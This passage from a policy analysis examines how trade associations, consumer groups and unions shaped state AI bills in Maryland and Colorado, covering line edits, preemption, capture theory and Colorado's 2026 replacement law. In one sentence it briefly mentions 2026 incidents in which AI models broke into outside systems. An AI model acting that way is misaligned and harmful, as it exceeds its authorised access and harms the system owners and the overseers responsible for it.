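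On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that replaces this ban with floor preemption, which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center defended a similar approach at the December panel. He wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave direct disagreements to ordinary conflict preemption, under which federal law prevails when a company cannot obey both. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety.

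The associations object that under a federal floor, companies would still face different rules in different states. "The real question is do you have a harmonized national approach or not?" Schruers asked. They are right that a floor would allow rules to vary. Suppose one state gives developers 15 days to report an incident, another 72 hours and a third 24 hours. A federal floor of 72 hours would make the 15-day rule irrelevant, but the 24-hour rule would remain, and any state could later set a 12-hour deadline. A federal ceiling of 72 hours would leave one deadline.

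The stricter the federal floor, the less state laws would vary. If Congress matched the strongest state law, as Butler proposed, few states would have much reason to go further, and companies would have something close to one standard, though a stricter one than most of them face now. A weak floor would change almost nothing, and the associations' objection would be entirely right. A weak ceiling would give companies their single rule by cancelling protections that some states have already passed.

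Neither kind of preemption in the FRONTIER Act would help many of the small businesses in the Chamber's letter, because the act applies to companies that train the largest models. An employer with staff in Colorado, Illinois and California would still have to follow three sets of rules on hiring software.

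## What other witnesses said about the same bills

Legislators deciding on a hiring software bill also hear from consumer groups, unions and state officials. Maryland is a good place to compare these witnesses with the trade associations. In early 2025, two of its committees held hearings, five days apart, on bills about AI in hiring, lending, housing and similar decisions. Several witnesses submitted edits by page and line, so readers can compare the changes each wanted to the same sentence.

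### Two bills with rival definitions

Senator Katie Fry Hester's SB 936 went before the Senate Finance Committee on 27 February, and Delegate Lily Qi's HB 1331 went before the House Economic Matters Committee on 4 March. The bills covered much the same ground but were separate texts. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services listed no House companion for SB 936 in its *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2025) on that bill, and it recorded no Senate companion for HB 1331.

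Both bills would have required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to write impact assessments and tell people when AI was helping to make decisions about them. HB 1331 had the higher fines, up to $10,000 for a violation and $25,000 for a repeat, but it barred suits for damages under the state's consumer protection act. SB 936 capped most fines at $1,000 and gave people a limited right to sue a deployer after filing a discrimination complaint and waiting 180 days.

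Witnesses cared most about how the bills defined a high-risk system. SB 936 covered a system only if someone had "specifically intended" it to make a consequential decision by itself or play a substantial part in one. HB 1331 covered any system that "when deployed, makes, or is a substantial factor in making" such a decision. TechNet asked Qi to adopt the Senate's wording, and the state AFL-CIO, a federation of labour unions, asked Hester to adopt the House's.

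Hester largely agreed with the unions. At the hearing she offered amendments that replaced her own definition with the "when deployed" version. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) wrote in a note on the hearing that SB 936 had started from a Virginia bill, presumably HB 2094, which Virginia's legislature had just passed and its governor vetoed the following month. TechNet's request would have brought Qi's bill closer to Virginia's too, and TechNet said it wanted Maryland's definitions to work alongside those of other states.

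Of the 28 people listed for SB 936 in the Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2025), only Hester, who introduced the bill, and two people who named no organisation supported it without amendments. Thirteen were in favour with amendments, eight were opposed, and four came to give information. The label "with amendments" is not very informative, since the AFL-CIO, an insurers' association and the Maryland Tech Council all chose it. AFT Maryland, a teachers' union, appreciated the bill's aims but warned that its loopholes would leave nearly all the protections "entirely ineffective". For HB 1331, the Maryland General Assembly lists 23 people, of whom two were in favour, 11 in favour with amendments and nine opposed.

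The technology industry was also divided. TechNet, Chamber of Progress and the Maryland Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 936, but the Maryland Tech Council (2025), which has over 800 members and is the state's largest association of technology companies, supported it with amendments and called for "a sensible framework". It took the same position on HB 1331.

### TechNet's edits

Margaret Durkin, who runs TechNet's work in Pennsylvania and the Mid-Atlantic, signed both of its letters. The first, TechNet (2025) on SB 936, has several pages of line edits.

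One of Durkin's proposed amendments would probably have widened the bill. SB 936 defined a developer as a company whose high-risk system was "offered, sold, leased, given, or otherwise provided to consumers" in Maryland. Durkin proposed "made available for use in the state" instead. Companies that make hiring software sell it to employers, not applicants, so on a literal reading of Hester's wording many vendors were not developers. Durkin's version would have covered them. She may only have wanted tidier language, but the change was an improvement, and neither the AFL-CIO nor Consumer Reports had asked for it.

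Most of her other edits would have narrowed the companies' duties. She wanted to add "and material" to the definition of an "intentional and substantial modification", the kind of change that requires a developer to update its disclosures. This was a modest request because the bill already required the change to be substantial.

The word "material" matters more where Durkin wanted it added after "foreseeable". SB 936 required companies to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination, and she asked to limit this to material risks. In the second letter, TechNet (2025) on HB 1331, she asked for the same insertion in eight places, one of them in a passage she also wanted to delete.

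Suppose a vendor's tests show that its tool passes 8 per cent of men and 7.5 per cent of women. At an employer with 250 female applicants, about one woman would miss an interview because of the gap, and the employer could fairly call that immaterial. If two million women apply across all the vendor's customers, the same gap would exclude 10,000. The letters do not define "material", so each company would decide whether to count its own customers or everyone's.

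In the HB 1331 letter, Durkin also asked Qi to exempt systems intended to perform "a narrow procedural task" or "a preparatory task" for a decision, along with 19 technologies such as spreadsheets and spam filters. Consumer Reports (2025) had already criticised the same two task exemptions in SB 936. Its policy analyst, Grace Gedye, pointed out that the bill didn't define "narrow procedural task" and that a vendor could describe scoring résumés as either kind of task. She also thought the exemptions were unnecessary because the bill separately excluded spell-checkers, spreadsheets and databases. If so, the exemptions could matter only for tools missing from that list, such as résumé scorers.

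EPIC (2025) traced the exemptions to the European Union's AI Act and argued that they do not suit Maryland, which has no equivalent of Europe's general privacy law to limit what an exempt tool may do with personal data.

TechNet's list includes "artificial intelligence-enabled video games", which could cover the games some employers ask applicants to play to measure traits such as attention or reaction time. Scherer (2025), in *Testimony of Matthew Scherer*, told the House committee that HB 1331 already had this exemption and that it would seem to exclude such tests from the bill. The Center for Democracy and Technology, where he works, had helped interview disabled workers who tried these tests, and participants said they felt discriminated against. Legislators could keep the exemption for entertainment and drop it for games that employers use to assess people.

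Durkin's exemption for banks breaks off mid-sentence in both letters. A bank, credit union or mortgage lender, or a company that provides services to one, would satisfy the law if a regulator had published guidance on high-risk AI "and such guidance or regulations". The missing words presumably set a condition on how strict the guidance must be, as comparable laws do. As drafted, any guidance would be enough to exempt lenders and the software vendors that serve them.

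The letter on HB 1331 also makes objections that apply to SB 936 instead. Durkin called "unlawful differential treatment or impact" vague, but that phrase comes from SB 936. She also asked Qi to remove a private right of action that HB 1331 did not create. She seems to have reused her earlier letter, which weakened her criticism of the definition. HB 1331 defined algorithmic discrimination as differential treatment that "negatively impacts" someone because of a protected characteristic, without the word "unlawful", so it might have covered practices that ordinary civil rights law permits.

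Chamber of Progress also reused an argument. January, opposing SB 936 for the association, urged Maryland to strengthen its civil rights and fair housing laws instead, to protect vulnerable people "online and offline", and cited Google's Responsible AI Practices. Kouri Marshall had told Colorado much the same a year earlier, with the same citation. January did attach a state-specific estimate by the association that the bill might cost Maryland's developers and deployers millions.

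### Three witnesses and one page

Donna Edwards, president of the Maryland State and DC AFL-CIO, also sent the Senate committee line edits. Edwards (2025) and Durkin proposed changes to several of the same passages.

Under SB 936, a person refused by a company could appeal to a human reviewer unless the company thought an appeal was not in that person's "best interest". Edwards and Durkin both asked Hester to delete lines 7 to 9 of page 19, which contained the end of this exception. Edwards wanted to remove the exception but keep the appeal. Durkin's deletion began at line 1 and also removed the appeal. She described the passage as a disclosure requirement. She also objected that the bill did not limit human review to what was "technically reasonable and practicable", so she might have accepted an appeal with that limit.

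The exception is hard to defend. Consumer Reports and EPIC both noted that people who think an appeal is against their interest can decide not to make one. Under Hester's amendment, a company could refuse an appeal only if the appeal would endanger the person's life or safety, as it might if a patient needed immediate treatment.

Another passage presumed that a system complied with the bill if it followed a listed framework, or one that was substantially equivalent "and at least as stringent". Durkin wanted to delete the stringency requirement because she found it too subjective. But "substantially equivalent" is hardly more objective, and without that requirement a somewhat weaker framework would qualify. Edwards deleted the whole presumption.

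Gedye explained why even the framework listed in the bill might be too weak. The bill relied on the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. This framework helps companies organise their work on risk but does not set how much risk is acceptable, so a company could tolerate a high risk of bias and still conform. Her point is relevant to every bill that protects companies for following a framework of this kind.

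Edwards struck out the entire section on exemptions, while Durkin proposed longer exemptions for insurers and new ones for lenders. Deleting the section would have removed provisions with a sensible purpose, such as those that keep the bill from interfering with legal investigations. Edwards gave no reasons for her individual deletions, so legislators would have had to work them out by comparing her deletions with the bill.

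The witnesses disagreed most about what companies must tell people. Durkin wanted to delete most of the disclosures that deployers owed consumers, arguing that they would confuse people, would expose trade secrets and could give "foreign adversaries" details of American AI systems. Scherer wanted companies to explain each decision within 24 hours, including the main factors, the sources of data and what the person could have done to get a different result.

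Durkin's last reason is the weakest. HB 1331 required a deployer to tell a person that it was using the system, for what purpose, and whom to contact, and to explain in plain language how the system worked. A rival government would learn little from a landlord's notice to a tenant. Scherer added that many developers already put such information in their marketing. The worry about trade secrets is more reasonable for the technical documents that developers give to buyers, but both bills exempted trade secrets.

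Scherer did not discuss a drawback of his proposal, which would bar deployers from using any system for which they could not give a "specific and accurate" explanation. Explaining a credit score built from a few known factors is easy. A large neural network may predict more accurately even though nobody can say exactly which factors produced a given result. Lenders have had to explain refusals for decades, as Scherer might point out, but banning every system that cannot be explained goes further than requiring explanations.

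### The evidence behind the consumer case

Consumer groups and unions gave legislators more evidence than TechNet did, whose two letters cite no study. EPIC gave figures from the study of New York City's hiring law that the Center for Democracy and Technology had cited in Colorado. Fewer than 20 of the 391 employers in the study had posted the audit reports or notices that the law required. The researchers attributed this partly to a definition that let employers decide whether the law applied to them, though some of the 391 may not have used software that the law covered.

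Gedye listed four faulty systems. A résumé-screening program rated playing high school lacrosse and being named Jared as the best predictors of success at work. Another program gave high marks for English to someone who answered only in German. A health care algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed, because it predicted spending instead of illness. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did only slightly better than a coin toss. Gedye wrote that a rejected applicant, unlike the owner of a toaster that explodes, has no sign that something is wrong.

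At least two of her four examples are failures of accuracy. A language test that cannot recognise German, or a sepsis tool that barely works, may fail every group equally. The bill's duty to prevent discrimination would not cover these failures, although its impact assessments might find some. The examples support testing whether software works at all, which was not the main focus of either bill.

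EPIC argued from public opinion, citing a Consumer Reports survey in which 72 per cent of American adults were uncomfortable with AI having a role in job interviews and 66 per cent with banks using it to decide on loans. In its testimony on HB 1331, EPIC (2025) added that 83 per cent would want to know what personal information a system had used about them. These figures show that people want disclosure, which is relevant to Durkin's claim that consumers would find it confusing, but they do not show that the software is unfair. EPIC also supported its claim about loans with an article whose headline says AI bias causes lenders to deny 80 per cent of Black mortgage applicants, a figure too high to be credible.

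Witnesses on the consumer side also shared wording. EPIC asked Qi to define "consumer" as a resident, an employee under the state's labour law or someone employed by a business in Maryland. Edwards gave Hester the same three categories in almost the same words. Edwards's definition of an independent auditor closely resembles the one in the Lawyers' Committee's model bill. EPIC and Scherer both used Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company, to show how firms abuse trade secrecy. Their testimony therefore contains fewer independent arguments than it has signatories, which is also often true of industry coalition letters.

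Scherer told the committee that AI had made "rapid and genuine progress" and showed promise in medical research, a concession the other consumer witnesses mostly left out. He also stressed that HB 1331 would not cover a chatbot unless someone used it in one of the listed decisions. Most uses of AI would have fallen outside the bill, which answers part of TechNet's warning that a "one-size-fits-all approach" could slow access to useful technology.

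None of these witnesses estimated what the bills would cost companies. The attorney general's office estimated that it might need up to 11 more staff, at up to $1.4 million in the first year, though the legislature's analysts considered the need unclear. This estimate complicates both sides' requests. TechNet wanted the attorney general to be the only enforcer, but with no power to write regulations, and wanted companies to be guaranteed 90 days to fix violations. Edwards wanted to change a "may" to "shall" in the provisions on the attorney general. Neither suggested how to pay for the work. Abrams (2025) testified for the office's Consumer Protection Division, which supported SB 936 with amendments.

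Neither bill seems to have reached a committee vote. FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protection* (2025) lists no action on SB 936 after the committee scheduled its hearing. HB 956, which TechNet preferred, advanced further. It would create a workgroup to study AI, which Durkin called the best first step. The House passed it 138–0, and the Senate passed an amended version 42–0 on 4 April, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *HB 956 Third Reading* (2025). Edwards (2025) had testified that the unions' support for the bill was conditional on a seat for labour.

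### What each side left out

No AI safety group is on either Maryland witness list, so the table compares three kinds of witness who did testify. The trade associations' column also includes NetChoice's testimony on SB 315, the Illinois frontier law. "Foregrounded" means the witness built the argument around the risk, and "mentioned" means the witness raised it in passing.

| Risk | Trade associations | Consumer and digital rights groups | Unions |
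|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Mentioned (TechNet, January) | Foregrounded (EPIC, Consumer Reports, Scherer) | Foregrounded (Edwards) |
| Privacy | Mentioned, as a danger of the notices (TechNet) | Mentioned (EPIC, Scherer) | Absent (Edwards) |
| Job loss | Absent (TechNet) | Absent (EPIC, Consumer Reports, Scherer) | Absent (Edwards) |
| Catastrophic misuse | Absent in Maryland (TechNet); mentioned in Illinois (NetChoice) | Absent (EPIC, Consumer Reports, Scherer) | Absent (Edwards) |
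| Loss of control | Absent in Maryland (TechNet); mentioned in Illinois (NetChoice) | Absent (EPIC, Consumer Reports, Scherer) | Absent (Edwards) |
| Cost of regulation | Foregrounded (TechNet, January, NetChoice) | Mentioned, for the attorney general only (EPIC) | Absent (Edwards) |
| Lost benefits | Mentioned (TechNet) | Mentioned (Scherer) | Absent (Edwards) |

The row on job loss is the most surprising, given that unions were testifying. Edwards asked Hester to cover decisions on wages, schedules, discipline, dismissal and much else, so her concern was how software manages people who have jobs. A year later, in testimony on a bill to retrain displaced workers, Edwards (2026) put job loss first. What witnesses raise evidently depends a good deal on the bill's subject. Chamber of Progress (2026) likewise made lost benefits its main argument when it opposed a later Maryland bill on chatbots,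 SB 827, beginning with the tools that residents use for education and accessibility.

SB 936 and the Illinois law show how different the two families of bill are. If a hiring program used across the country wrongly rejected 100,000 women and each lost $20,000 in wages, the $2 billion loss would not be a catastrophic risk under Illinois's SB 315, because lost wages are not property damage and no model committed a crime or helped with a weapon. If a model gave someone expert help with a biological weapon, it would not be a high-risk system under either Maryland bill, because it made no decision about anyone's job, loan or home.

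A consumer advocate who leaves biological weapons out of testimony on a hiring bill is keeping to the subject. So was Amy Bos of NetChoice, who concentrated on the audit in SB 315 and the vagueness of its terms and had no reason to discuss tenant screening. But legislators have limited time and money for AI, and this kind of testimony doesn't help them divide it between catastrophic risks and harms in hiring and housing. Bos did not estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and nobody in Maryland estimated how many residents had lost a home or a job to faulty software. Scherer acknowledged that there was no clear picture of how many companies use such software.

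Trade associations have an advantage in describing the combined burden of the two families of bill, because NetChoice, Chamber of Progress, TechNet and CCIA have lobbied on both. BSA testified in Illinois on high-risk uses in April 2026, and the member list it attached includes OpenAI, one of the developers most affected by frontier laws. The consumer groups and unions at the Maryland hearings did not raise frontier models.

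The separation is incomplete. The AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition and a group that campaigns for secure AI both testified in favour of HB 1250, Maryland's 2026 chatbot bill, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup*. The Maryland Tech Council, which had backed both of the 2025 bills with amendments, opposed it. Chatbots may bring the two camps together because they raise concerns about both everyday consumer harm and whether companies can control their models.

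### What larger studies can show about the states

Two hearings in one state are a small sample. Three recent studies examine more material, although two of them concern federal bodies.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 comments that people and organisations had sent to federal agencies on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the citations and compared types of commenter, allowing for comment length. In a test, the model found 81 to 90 per cent of the citations marked by hand.

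A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, compared with roughly seven for trade associations and coalitions (1.7 times as many) and nine for civil society groups (2.3 times as many). The difference between the associations and the civil society groups was not statistically significant, so the finding that businesses cite less evidence than civil society groups can't be extended to the associations that speak for them. The associations differed from civil society groups mainly in the kind of source they cited. They cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses but research articles at about the same rate, whereas civil society groups cited more than three times as many research articles as businesses.

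TechNet's Maryland letters cite no research, so they look more like the business comments in this study than the trade association comments. One plausible reason is that a federal agency must consider the comments it receives and a court may later review the rule, so associations have an incentive to put legal authorities on the record, whereas a state committee can ignore a letter without explanation. If that is right, associations may give state legislators less evidence than Tran and colleagues' results suggest.

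The study's title refers to the distinction between an "honest broker", who widens the choices before officials, and an "issue advocate", who narrows them. Tran and colleagues place civil society groups in the first category because they cite many kinds of source. The Maryland testimony gives some reason to doubt this, because EPIC, an advocacy group, cited a great deal but did so to support one position. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how commenters used their citations. They also found that 38 organisations produced more than half of all citations to an organisation's own work. Of those 38, 13 were civil society groups and six were trade associations or coalitions.

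Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, read the testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one people testified, but Leach describes industry representatives as ten of sixteen participants, so their share was either about 48 or about 63 per cent, depending on which total is right. The only trade associations among the witnesses represented news publishers and broadcasters, and the technology companies mostly sent their own executives.

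Leach identified three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead it. The senators sometimes dropped the witnesses' caveats. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI could not yet help cure cancer or address climate change, but at a later hearing the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

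Some of these ideas also appeared in Maryland. Durkin's warning about foreign adversaries is a version of the third idea. At the Senate, an IBM executive asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses instead of the technology itself, and Durkin similarly asked Qi to regulate "specifically defined use cases". These similarities don't show that the arguments spread from Washington to Annapolis, since companies that belong to associations may make the same case everywhere. Leach chose the passages to illustrate each idea and did not count how often each one appeared, and her paper is openly critical of the industry.

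The Senate hearings, unlike Maryland's, included testimony from computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Russell also told the senators that human-level AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. People who worry about advanced AI often have high expectations of it, so the same witness can be concerned about catastrophe and enthusiastic about benefits.

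Of the three studies, only Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, looked at states. They analysed reports from AI committees in 18 states, including Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois and Texas but not Maryland. They scored how each report covered the benefits of AI in each of nine areas, such as health or education, giving no points if it left them out, one if it mentioned them briefly and two if it discussed them in depth. They scored risks the same way.

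The 18 reports scored higher on benefits than on risks in every area they covered in detail. For government services, they scored 30 of a possible 36 points on benefits and 21 on risks. For health, the scores were 23 and 17. No report mentioned a risk in agriculture. The difference is too consistent to be chance, but that doesn't show that lobbying caused it. Eleven of the 18 committees had economic growth among their stated aims and ten had better government services, so many were looking for benefits from the start.

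Migineishvili and colleagues also compared the risks in the reports with those in a large database of research on AI risk. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 61 per cent of the reports and 70 per cent of the research documents. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appeared in 13 per cent of the reports (two or three of them) and 57 per cent of the research documents. None of the reports discussed AI that pursues its own goals or conflicts with human goals, while 48 per cent of the research documents did.

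The comparison somewhat favours the research, because the database consists of documents written to classify risks, while a committee report has other purposes. One of the study's authors also works at the Center for Democracy and Technology, Scherer's employer, which has its own position on state bills. But the counts match the Maryland hearings, where witnesses spent hours on discrimination and left loss of control out of their written testimony. The committees wrote their reports before the 2026 incidents in which models broke into outside systems, and before Illinois and New York had their current frontier laws, so reports written now might give such risks more attention.

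## How far the associations changed the laws

State AI committees wrote more about the benefits of AI than about its risks. This emphasis suited the trade associations, but that doesn't show they caused it. Colorado dropped several duties that technology companies disliked, and repeated amendments narrowed California's AB 1018. The associations' influence on these changes is also unclear, because public officials in both states had asked for some of them.

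### What would count as capture

An association has influenced a law if the law would have been different without it. Regulatory capture is a more serious charge. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use the term for cases in which an industry consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture must define the public interest in terms that others can dispute. They must also show that policy moved away from it, and that the industry's efforts plausibly caused a good part of the move.

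Capture can also be weak or strong. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces a rule's benefit to the public but doesn't eliminate it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one. So a critic could consistently call Colorado's second law weakly captured and still prefer it to no law.

Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, point out that many studies have shown government decisions matching an industry's wishes, but few have ruled out other explanations. Legislators may be representing their voters, or the industry and the public may want the same thing. Older work on capture often cites an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, told a railway president that the new federal railway commission could be made useful to the railways. The letter shows what Olney expected, not what the commission did.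 A trade association's letter to a committee likewise shows only what the association wanted.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists 15 channels through which companies could cause such a shift. Of the 17 AI policy experts interviewed about them, 15 mentioned agenda-setting, which includes framing a problem in a way that favours the industry. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy to legislators, ten influence through academics, and nine control over what information officials see. The interviews concerned general-purpose AI, and the experts could report only what they had noticed, so the counts do not show which channels have the most effect.

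Most of these channels appear in the state record. CCIA's landscape reports are a form of agenda-setting, and testimony is a form of advocacy. Wei and colleagues left private threats, including threats of lawsuits, out of their analysis because they thought them less relevant in the United States. NetChoice regularly reminds legislators that it sues states, which suggests that Wei and colleagues may have dismissed this channel too quickly. They also stress that some industry participation is desirable because regulators need technical knowledge. TechNet provided an example when it suggested to Maryland that the law should cover developers who sell to employers.

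The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* treats regulatory capture as already happening and categorizes the methods that large AI companies use. Its list of methods can show how influence might work, but it isn't evidence that any of them changed a particular law.

Opponents of AI laws use capture theory too. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that laws written for one technology invite capture because the largest companies have the most to gain from shaping them. He prefers to leave most problems to general rules on fraud, injury and contract, which judges can adapt. Workday's draft gives his argument some support. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly feared the opposite result, weak regulation or none. Both could happen, since a company may prefer no law but still want to draft one if it expects a law to pass.

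### Colorado's first attempt to agree

Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 on 17 May 2024 "with reservations", according to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*. He disliked its "complex compliance regime" and asked legislators to improve the law before it took effect in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported that the Consumer Technology Association and some companies had urged him to reject the bill. They did not get a veto, but Polis shared some of their objections.

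A week later 16 organisations thanked him for his concerns in a letter, AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024). AFSA represents lenders, and the other signatories included TechNet, CCIA, Chamber of Progress and the Colorado Hospital Association. They complained that the bill had passed in under four weeks and that its text had followed amendments to a Connecticut bill, so people in Colorado had to watch another legislature to learn what changes to expect. They asked to take part in a task force and warned that a later start date would not reduce the bill's risks.

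In June, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the law's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, published their aims for a revision. According to the Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group to address Colorado’s lingering AI law* (2025), they wanted a definition of AI closer to other governments' and enforcement by the attorney general after the fact instead of disclosure in advance. Both aims suited the industry. But the officials also wanted to concentrate the duties on developers and spare small businesses that only use AI in other companies' software. BSA and SIIA had been arguing for the reverse in several states, so the officials were not simply repeating the associations' requests.

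The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force had 26 members, including lobbyists, four legislators, TechNet's Colorado director, the heads of two state business groups, and people from the AFL-CIO, Consumer Reports and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The agendas in its *Report and Recommendations* (2025) list 14 presentations by companies, investors and trade associations, including two by TechNet, and seven by non-profit groups and university researchers. Despite giving twice as many presentations, the industry did not win agreement on its terms. The report recorded "firm disagreement" on the definition of "substantial factor", the duty of care, the small-business exemption, a period to fix violations before the state could act, trade secrets, appeals and the start date.

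Chamber of Progress' comment to the task force, *Implementation and potential modification of SB 24-205*, is dated 17 December 2025, but Kouri Marshall must have written it in 2024. A copy was online by January 2025, and the task force held its last meeting on 31 January 2025. Marshall also asked the task force to recommend a delay to a legislative committee, which would have made no sense after the task force had reported. BSA's mark-up of the law, in a file on the Colorado General Assembly's website, is dated 18 December 2024, one day after the corrected date of Marshall's comment. Both reached the task force just before its hearing on 20 December.

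Marshall asked for a delay "at a minimum", although his organisation had signed the May letter that said a delay would not help. He also wanted sector-specific rules instead of the general law, and he opposed the push by consumer and labour groups to extend that law to more companies.

In April 2025 Rodriguez introduced SB 25-318 to soften the law. The bill would have reduced the right to appeal, removed a duty to report discrimination risks to the state, and exempted employers with fewer than 100 workers instead of 50. The industry still would not support it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25-318* (2025) lists the Colorado Technology Association as opposed, TechNet as seeking amendments and the AFL-CIO as neutral. TechNet's Ruthie Barko wanted the law to apply only where no person reviewed the decision, according to The Sum & Substance's *In a surprise move, legislators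 kill bill to loosen AI regulations*. She also objected that the bill gave companies only seven days to fix a violation. The Sum & Substance is the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's news site, so it is a good source on what business wanted but less neutral on the bill's merits.

Kjersten Forseth of the AFL-CIO said that labour had given industry "90% of what they wanted", The Colorado Sun (2025) reported. Her figure is a negotiator's estimate, but Rodriguez had clearly conceded a lot. He asked the committee to kill the bill because neither side was happy with it, and the committee agreed by 5 votes to 2. This left in place the stricter law that the associations had spent a year trying to change.

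Public officials, as well as the associations, wanted more time. Weiser (2025), in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, asked for a year's delay. He thought businesses using AI should disclose it but should not have to write impact assessments, which he called costly. He said checking them across so many organisations would be "a massive enforcement challenge" for his office. On the day of the hearing, Polis, Weiser, Denver's mayor and three members of Congress, all Democrats, asked the legislature to postpone the law until January 2027. An amendment to postpone it until then had just failed in committee by one vote.

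### The August deal

Polis put the law on the agenda of a special session in August 2025, and Rodriguez offered another rewrite, SB25B-004. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25B-004* (2025) lists 26 witnesses in favour, 14 asking for amendments, three opposed and two neutral. The supporters included disability groups, unions and the AARP, which represents older Americans. TechNet and CCIA asked for amendments, as did the governor's technology office and the state's office for economic development. NetChoice opposed the bill.

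On Sunday 24 August consumer advocates, some technology companies and others reached a tentative deal, but by Monday morning it was falling apart, mainly over how liable developers and deployers should be when their software discriminates. Rodriguez told the Senate that business, consumer groups, labour and educators had agreed, "but big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability", The Colorado Sun reported. He then replaced the whole rewrite with a delay from February to 30 June 2026. His co-sponsor, Brianna Titone, removed her name in protest and told colleagues that large companies "do not want compromise", according to The Colorado Sun.

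This is the best evidence of influence in the Colorado record. A proposal with broad support disappeared within a day after one group objected. Kiowa County Press reported that Meghan Pensyl of BSA said the deal "fell short", which confirms part of the account. But Rodriguez and Titone had just lost, and both had reason to blame an unpopular opponent. The governor and technology leaders had wanted the legislature to return to the subject in 2026 anyway, and the Colorado Chamber thanked Rodriguez for the delay. The sponsors also said "big tech", which may mean individual companies more than their associations.

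In August, every core provision of Colorado's law survived, including impact assessments and appeals, and Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* argued afterwards that the industry had therefore not won. But the delay gave opponents another session to change the law, and by May the impact assessments were gone.

### The working group and the replacement

Polis appointed a second group in October 2025, with 19 voting members and no legislators or lobbyists. Only five people from the first task force returned. One of them, Loren Furman, is chief executive of the Colorado Chamber, so business associations were still represented. Polis asked for policies that would "mitigate bias, avoid ambiguity, facilitate innovation", and wrote that Colorado "should not go it alone".

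On 17 March 2026 Polis announced that the working group had unanimously agreed on a framework, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026). Furman welcomed its treatment of liability and its refusal to create a new right to sue. The group met in private, which may have made compromise easier, but outsiders can't tell which member asked for a given clause or who gave way on it.

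The bill that followed, SB 26-189, moved from introduction to signature in 13 days. News From The States (2026) called it "scaled-down". Civil rights groups, including the ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition, still testified in support at the first hearing, according to the Colorado General Assembly's record. The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* reported that no witness asked the committee to reject the bill, though the AFL-CIO regretted the loss of impact assessments and risk analyses. Rodriguez said his 2024 law "was pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been ahead of his time, according to CBS News.

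The table compares what business groups had sought with what the legislature enacted.

| Request | Who else wanted it | Reason officials gave | Law of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later start | Governor, attorney general, Denver's mayor, three members of Congress | More time to agree on a workable law | 1 January 2027 |
| Lighter duties for businesses that use AI | Attorney general | Assessments are costly, and the state could not easily police them | Assessments and risk programmes removed |
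| No joint liability for discrimination | Working group | Companies should answer for a tool's intended use | Shares according to fault |
| Fewer appeals to companies | Universities and colleges; governor and attorney general | Complaints should go to the attorney general | Human review where "commercially reasonable" |
| Longer period to fix violations | Working group, which proposed 90 days | Part of the compromise | 60 days, until 2030 |
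| Coverage only where no person reviews the decision | Nobody outside business, on the public record | None | Refused; a score or ranking can count even if a person decides |
| Wider exemption for small firms | Attorney general, for start-ups | Young companies need room to grow | Exemption abolished |

The associations wanted most of the changes in the first five rows, but in each case someone with no product to sell wanted a similar change or accepted it. The strongest example is Weiser, who argued against impact assessments because of his own office's workload. Removing the assessments matched what some of the industry wanted, but it is hard to credit to BSA, which wrote the most about them and had been willing to keep them.

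The terms became less favourable to business in the last weeks. The March framework gave companies 90 days to fix a violation, but the enacted law gives them 60, with an end date that Rodriguez insisted on. The framework did not restrict contracts between developers and deployers, whereas the law forbids either company to pass liability for its own discrimination to the other. The Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* presented this limit as a way to balance responsibility. The law also dropped the 2024 protection for companies that follow recognised risk standards, although Marshall had welcomed a safe harbour in April 2024.

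### xAI and the federal government

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law on 9 April 2026. The company argued that designing an AI model is protected speech and that the law would force it to rebuild its product to fit the state's idea of fairness. On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case, its first attempt to join a challenge to a state AI law. Colorado's attorney general and xAI then jointly asked the court to suspend enforcement, and the court agreed on 27 April. The new bill appeared four days later.

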